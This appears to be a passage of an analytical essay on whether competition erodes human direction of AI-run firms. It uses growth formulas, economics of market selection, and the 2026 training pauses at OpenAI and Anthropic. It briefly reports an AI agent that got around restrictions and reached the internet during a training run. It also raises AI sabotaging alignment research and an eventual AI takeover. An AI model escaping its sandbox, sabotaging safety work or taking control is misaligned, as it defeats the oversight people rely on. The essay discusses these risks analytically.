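| A single loss of 10% | 90% | 90% | 47% |
| Growth slower by 1 percentage point a year | 90% | 61% | 38% |
| Growth slower by 10 points a year | 37% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A firm can fall behind in this way without failing. If A grows by 5 per cent a year and B by 4, B will still be about seven times its original size after 50 years. But if many firms are like A and many like B, people will direct a shrinking share of the economy. If the gap in growth rates were 10 percentage points, they would soon direct almost none of it.

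The costs of delay calculated earlier were losses of yearly profit, so they could slow growth too. Suppose both firms reinvest all their profit and earn the same return. If B loses a share c of its profit every year, its growth rate is lower by the same proportion, and its relative size depends on how many times larger A has become (G):

B's size relative to A's = G^(−c)

If human direction costs B 0.5 per cent of its profit, B will still be 98 per cent of A's size when A has grown 100-fold, and 95 per cent when A has grown 10,000-fold. If it costs B 25 per cent, those figures fall to 32 and 10 per cent. AI could make this growth happen within a few years instead of centuries, but the percentages would be the same.

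Christiano gave Critch a similar argument about saving. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income when the average is 99 per cent would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The formula gives a smaller loss, about 31 per cent. Either way, people could spend a few per cent of their income on things other than growth for a very long time without losing most of their influence. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but worried about the early years, when companies that ignored human values might gain ground quickly because their rivals had failed to agree on limits.

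A one-time loss can also lead to lasting ones. If A takes the only good warehouse site in a city while B spends a month on safety checks, B may pay higher delivery costs for decades. The formulas leave this out because they assume both firms always have the same opportunities.

They also assume that A's lack of human direction does it no harm. If A's AI starts pursuing the wrong goal, nobody can correct it. Suppose that 1 per cent of firms like A collapse this way each year, while firms like B grow 1 point more slowly but never collapse. The two groups would grow at about the same rate, though the surviving A firms would look like winners.

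### Does alignment keep costing more?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that competition gives people no reason to let AI own the capital. An owner could let AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still keep the proceeds. The firm would then be as fast as any rival, because it would not have to wait for board meetings like those in Critch's example. But this works only if the AI stays loyal without supervision, so human direction would still take effort, spent on making the AI trustworthy rather than on meetings.

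Davidson gives a reason to think firms would have to do most of that work only once. While companies are handing over their decisions, they could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems are aligned well enough to help, each generation can make the next one safer. If they aren't, they may sabotage the research, which would lead to the more familiar danger of an AI takeover. Either way, AI probably wouldn't remain slightly misaligned for decades.

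Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposite view. Alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex, so that every generation brings a new cost. In the extreme version, people can compete only by using AI that diverts more than 99 per cent of the value it creates to its own ends. Davidson found this coherent but not very likely. He guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

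Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always remain real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king now has little say over how they are raised or spent. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, and his successors gave up more power under the threat of similar conflict. The example therefore better supports the claim that owners can become figureheads than the claim that they won't notice it happening.

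Another of the paper's authors expected the safety work to make AI perform much worse. Developers might know how to build an aligned AI, but competition would stop them from using the method. Owners might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Anyone who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime, so others would feel pressure to accept too. In that case, people would lose control because they cared too little about the distant future, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

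David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that competition selects for growth at the expense of whatever else people value. A society that wanted to protect human values would have to keep policing those who pursued growth alone, which Duvenaud compared to the way the body spends resources on fighting cancer. This would be a lasting cost, but it would not put B at a disadvantage if both firms paid the same tax to fund the policing. A country that policed its firms while its rivals did not would be at a disadvantage.

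Such countries would need an agreement, and alignment alone may not produce one. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, these representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. One of its authors confirmed this claim in a discussion of the paper. For example, each of Critch's boards could have a loyal AI that accurately described the race to the bottom, and the boards might still be unable to stop it.

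### How to tell which cost firms are paying

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the gap between the two kinds of firm several times and see whether it kept widening. A single comparison can't show this, because after ten years a firm that lost 10 per cent at the start is about as far behind its rivals as one that grew 1 percentage point more slowly each year.

Detecting a 1-point gap in growth between firms with and without human direction would take roughly 800 pairs of similar firms for one year, or 80 pairs for ten years, if luck affects growth as much as in the earlier comparison of AI and human strategists. Studying firms when they stop consulting people would be easier. If human direction had set them back only once, by an amount they could make up, they would jump in size once and then grow at the old rate. If it had been slowing their growth, they would keep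 growing faster afterwards.

A firm's own accounts could provide evidence sooner. Suppose the grocery firm spends $2 million on testing its first AI manager. If it can reuse the tests and checking the next model costs only $200,000, most of the cost was one-time. If it spends $2 million on every new model, the cost recurs but matters less as the firm grows. The danger to human direction arises if the cost grows with the firm, so that testing and approval take 10 per cent of profit however large the firm becomes.

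AI companies could publish similar figures for each model, including how many days safety work and human approval added to its development. If the added delay shrank from one model to the next, that would support the critic's view that B loses time mainly once. If the delay stayed the same or grew while rivals skipped the work, that would support the defender's view.

Simulations could measure the cost of the condition in the two-team model. Andon Labs could give one copy of a model A's instructions for running a vending machine business and another copy B's, then compare their balances after one, two and four simulated years. If B's balance stayed at 95 per cent of A's, B would have borne a one-time cost. If it fell from 95 to 90 and then to 81 per cent, B would be falling about 5 per cent further behind A each year. Results vary so much between runs that Andon would need many copies of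 each. It should also change B's goal halfway through to check that each copy follows human direction, because the balance of a copy that kept pursuing the old goal wouldn't measure the cost of that direction.

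## If competition dictates the goal, what is left for people to set?

The right to choose a firm's goals is worth little if every goal but one leads to bankruptcy. The grocery firm's directors might have full control of their AI and vote to put housebound customers first. If every firm that did so had to close within a few years, the directors' only real choice would be between profit and closure.

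### Selection without intention

Economists have long argued that competition produces profit-seeking behaviour whether or not anyone intends it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that managers can't know which action will earn the most, so "maximise profit" doesn't tell them what to do. They guess, follow habits and copy whoever seems to be succeeding. Competition then eliminates the firms that lose money and leaves the profitable ones, whatever their managers intended.

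Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving would be on that road. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict this without knowing the travellers' plans.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He thought firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, much as the leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. A firm that happens to behave this way earns the money to expand, and one that doesn't will shrink unless outsiders keep funding it. Alchian had required only that survivors make some profit, which leaves more room for other goals.

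In 1964 another economist, Sidney Winter, examined the conditions under which Friedman's argument works. A firm's behaviour has to persist. Friedman had allowed that it might come from chance, but a firm that has one lucky year will expand and then do no better than anyone else. Profitable firms also have to grow. If the owners of the best grocery firm in a city are content with twenty vans, weaker firms can go on serving everyone else. And competition can only select from the firms that exist, so if none of them maximises profit, the survivors won't either.

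Conditions must also stay the same for long enough. A firm with no spare vans does best in calm years and worst in a crisis. If crises come often enough, more cautious firms will survive alongside it.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that survival and profit can conflict. In their model, a firm's cash reserve rises and falls at random, and its owners decide how much to take out. The policy worth most to investors is to pay out everything above a certain level. A firm that follows it never builds up a large reserve, so a run of losses eventually ruins it. A firm that pays out less has some chance of lasting forever. After enough time, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers.

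### When selection is strict

Selection is strictest, and a firm has almost no slack, when rivals have equally low costs, customers will switch to save a few cents, new firms can enter easily, and nobody will lend to a firm that earns less than it could.

Suppose the grocery firm's rivals can't afford to charge less than $97 for a typical order, while the firm can supply the same order for $94, including the return its investors require. With 400,000 orders a year, it has $1.2 million of slack, more than enough to cover a service to housebound customers that loses $500,000. If a new rival enters and charges $95, the slack falls to $400,000, and the directors must shrink the service or persuade the investors to accept a lower return.

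Real firms often have a lot of room to choose. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. The better plant could give away nearly half its output and still match the weaker one.

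That overstates the slack, though. The data usually measure output by sales value, so a plant that charges high prices can look efficient. The least productive plants are also more likely to close. And although the gap shows that plants can survive with very different results, many of the weaker ones may be trying to maximise profit and doing it badly.

An earlier study by Syverson shows the effect of competition more directly. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so plants compete only with others nearby. Where construction was dense and builders had many suppliers, the productivity gap between the weakest and strongest plants was smaller. Competition had removed some of the inefficiency, but only where customers could easily switch suppliers.

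### What managers do with slack

Some of the best evidence on how managers use their freedom comes from laws that American states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the laws' effects in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Each state's law applied to companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were, so the economists could compare neighbouring plants whose parent companies had different protection.

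Managers with more protection paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. These managers mostly avoided difficult decisions, and few seem to have used their freedom to build empires or pursue a social mission.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied the same laws in 2010 and found that performance fell in industries with weak competition, but that the laws had no significant effect in competitive industries. This supports Friedman where competition is strong, but it also means that something other than competition had been keeping managers focused on profit in much of the economy.

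The pressure seems to have weakened since then. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues reported in 2020 that productivity differences between US businesses had widened since the 1980s, while businesses had become less likely to hire when their productivity rose. Strict selection would produce the opposite. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated the same year that the average markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of one more unit, had risen from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. Other economists dispute the size of the increase, which varies with the expenses counted in that cost. Most of the increase came from firms whose markups were already high, so a typical firm may have gained no slack.

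### Would AI shrink the slack?

AI could reduce slack by making it cheaper to start a rival firm and quicker to copy a successful one. It could also help the best firms to pull further ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how fast a leader improves compared with how fast others catch up:

leader's cost advantage = improvement per month × months that rivals need to copy it

Suppose the grocery firm cuts its costs by 1 per cent every three months, and its rivals, who find no improvements of their own, take a year to copy each one. The firm stays about 4 per cent ahead. If AI makes both improvement and copying three times as fast, the lead is still 4 per cent. If improvements come three times as fast but rivals can copy each one within a month, the lead falls to 1 per cent. But if the improvements depend on private data or on computing power that rivals can't get, copying might take longer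 than before, and the lead would grow.

Slack can also move from one firm to another. When advertising prices rise, for example, some of the gain from automation goes to the platform. The grocery firm could adopt excellent AI and have no more freedom than before, while its suppliers of AI and advertising gained a great deal. The directors and owners of a few technology companies might then have the most room to choose goals.

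### Constraints, aims and proceeds

Even a firm that has to compete hard leaves people several things to decide.

| What people choose | Example from the grocery firm | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on how the firm makes money | Its AI may not lie to suppliers | The profit lost, unless rivals have to obey the same rule |
| Aims within its slack | It serves housebound customers at a loss | The amount of slack |
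| Uses of the proceeds | Its owners spend their dividends on a hospital | How much the firm must reinvest to keep up |

A constraint on every firm need not put any of them at a disadvantage. If the law punishes every grocer that deceives its suppliers, an honest grocer doesn't need spare profit to stay honest. People can therefore choose goals together that competition would keep them from choosing separately. They also only have to agree on a few things a firm must not do, which is easier than specifying everything a good firm should do.

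People decide how to use the proceeds after the competition is over, so that choice might be the safest of these. Christiano and Critch disagreed about this when they discussed Critch's "production web".

Christiano accepted that competition would make firms produce and save a great deal, but argued that it does not determine what society does with "the ultimate proceeds from that investment". A firm with aligned AI could join the same network of trades as its rivals, produce as efficiently as they do, then give the money to its shareholders, who could spend it on schools, art or anything else.

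Critch replied that the money might never reach them. He expected competition to favour "entities with no plan for what to do with resources" except to acquire more. A firm that pays for a school has less left to invest than a rival that doesn't. In the limit, every firm would invest as efficiently as possible, and Critch thought humans could not exist under those conditions.

Christiano answered the point about investment by citing a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman, *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder Than Just Spreading*, which considers the most extreme version of this contest, a race to settle other star systems. Shulman argued that a group that values happiness can expand as hard as one that values only expansion, then spend its resources on happiness once there is little left to gain by expanding. The group would give up very little by having this purpose,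 even over cosmic lengths of time.

The same reasoning applies on Earth if the cost of looking after people stays fixed while the economy grows. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one spends 1 per cent of its starting income every year on feeding people. If that bill never rises, the group will always be within about 1 per cent of its rival's size. If the bill is always 1 per cent of current income, the group will be about 9 per cent smaller than its rival by the time the rival has grown 10,000-fold. Neither loss would come close to eliminating the group.

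The cost of supporting people could rise much faster in a world like Critch's production web. If factories and data centres compete with farms for land, food could become far more expensive, and a group that feeds people would fall further behind its competitors.

The argument also assumes that property rights are secure. Christiano himself thought competition was most likely to cause harm through insecure property rights, or through war between groups that save more and groups that save less. A group that has lost only 1 per cent of its wealth to other goals can still lose everything to a rival willing to use force.

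Postponing the spending creates another problem, because a board that tells its AI to grow now and help people later must still be able to give the second instruction when the time comes. For years it would have no reason to test whether it could, because everyone would want growth. The directors could test it early by diverting a small part of each year's profit to something with no commercial benefit to the firm.

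### Shareholders who want more than money

If only the proceeds mattered, shareholders could let the firm maximise profit and do good with their dividends. Another participant in the discussion with Critch objected that a higher share price can leave shareholders worse off. A company may raise its value by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by exploiting customers who also own its stock. Someone who owns shares in two competitors may lose on one what they gain on the other.

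Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make a similar point in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argue that leaving good works to shareholders makes sense only if the harm a company does is separable from how it makes its profits, or if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Often they can't. For example, preventing pollution can cost far less than cleaning it up.

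The grocery firm would add $500,000 to its profit by ending deliveries to housebound customers. But its vans already pass nearby, and a charity that had to buy its own vans might need $1.5 million to provide the same service. Shareholders who care about these customers would be better off giving up the $500,000. So how the firm makes money matters even to people who will control all the proceeds.

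Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such policies. They also explain why shareholders who care might still sell to a bidder who plans to end the deliveries. Each small shareholder knows their own decision won't settle the outcome, so they may accept a slightly higher price without feeling responsible. The bidder wins, even though most shareholders would have voted to keep the deliveries. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

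Laws against takeovers would make this harder, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's results suggest that many managers would use the extra protection to make their lives easier. A binding vote on the particular policy would be a more precise remedy because it would leave other takeover pressure in place.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two AI companies gave up time they could have used to get ahead, in an industry that many of their own staff considered very competitive. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer to slow down together.

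OpenAI's halt began on 20 September, when an AI agent got around the company's restrictions and reached the internet during a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had considered training safe because it assumed that the model could not go online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

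OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then it had also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

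Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

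Part of an AI company's slack is time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay in everything a company did would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

But Anthropic delayed only one part of its work. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the six-week delay, assuming that Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The result suggests that a company can accept a delay that sounds large without losing much progress,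 though it doesn't measure how many customers or how much revenue Anthropic might lose.

A constraint that applies to every new model could have a larger effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

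Critics thought this was far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compared the new promise to slowing down to 85.

### Values or good business?

The pauses show that competition did not force these companies to train their models continuously. It is harder to tell whether they gave up profit for another goal. OpenAI had a security failure to repair, and a company that cared only about money might also have paused, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down, although President Trump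 had ruled out "putting on brakes".

Anthropic's caution may also help its business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took much more interest in the practice after a few candidates told them this. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But if caution attracts enough good researchers, a pure profit maximiser would be cautious too. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a delay will cost.

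As in Alchian's account, the company's motives may make no difference to whether it survives, but they affect what it will do when caution is no longer profitable. A company that is cautious for commercial reasons will race as soon as racing earns more, while one that values caution for itself will stay cautious until its slack runs out.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. A leader has room to pause, and it gains if everyone else slows down too. OpenAI, which Karpf described as losing to Anthropic, also paused, but only after something went wrong. Neither case shows a trailing company choosing to fall further behind as a precaution.

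Rules that apply to all the companies would make this question less important, because no company would have to use its own slack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions to slow down. OpenAI now also supports shared standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice, but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

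Even if every American company accepted the same limits, they would still face foreign competition. Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

Anthropic will face a more revealing choice in January. Suppose its security and alignment still fall short of the standard it set, and a rival has since released a better model. If Anthropic starts on schedule anyway, that would suggest that its slack, or its willingness to use it, had run out after six weeks. If it delays a second time despite being behind, that would be much better evidence that its people can still choose a goal their competitors don't share.
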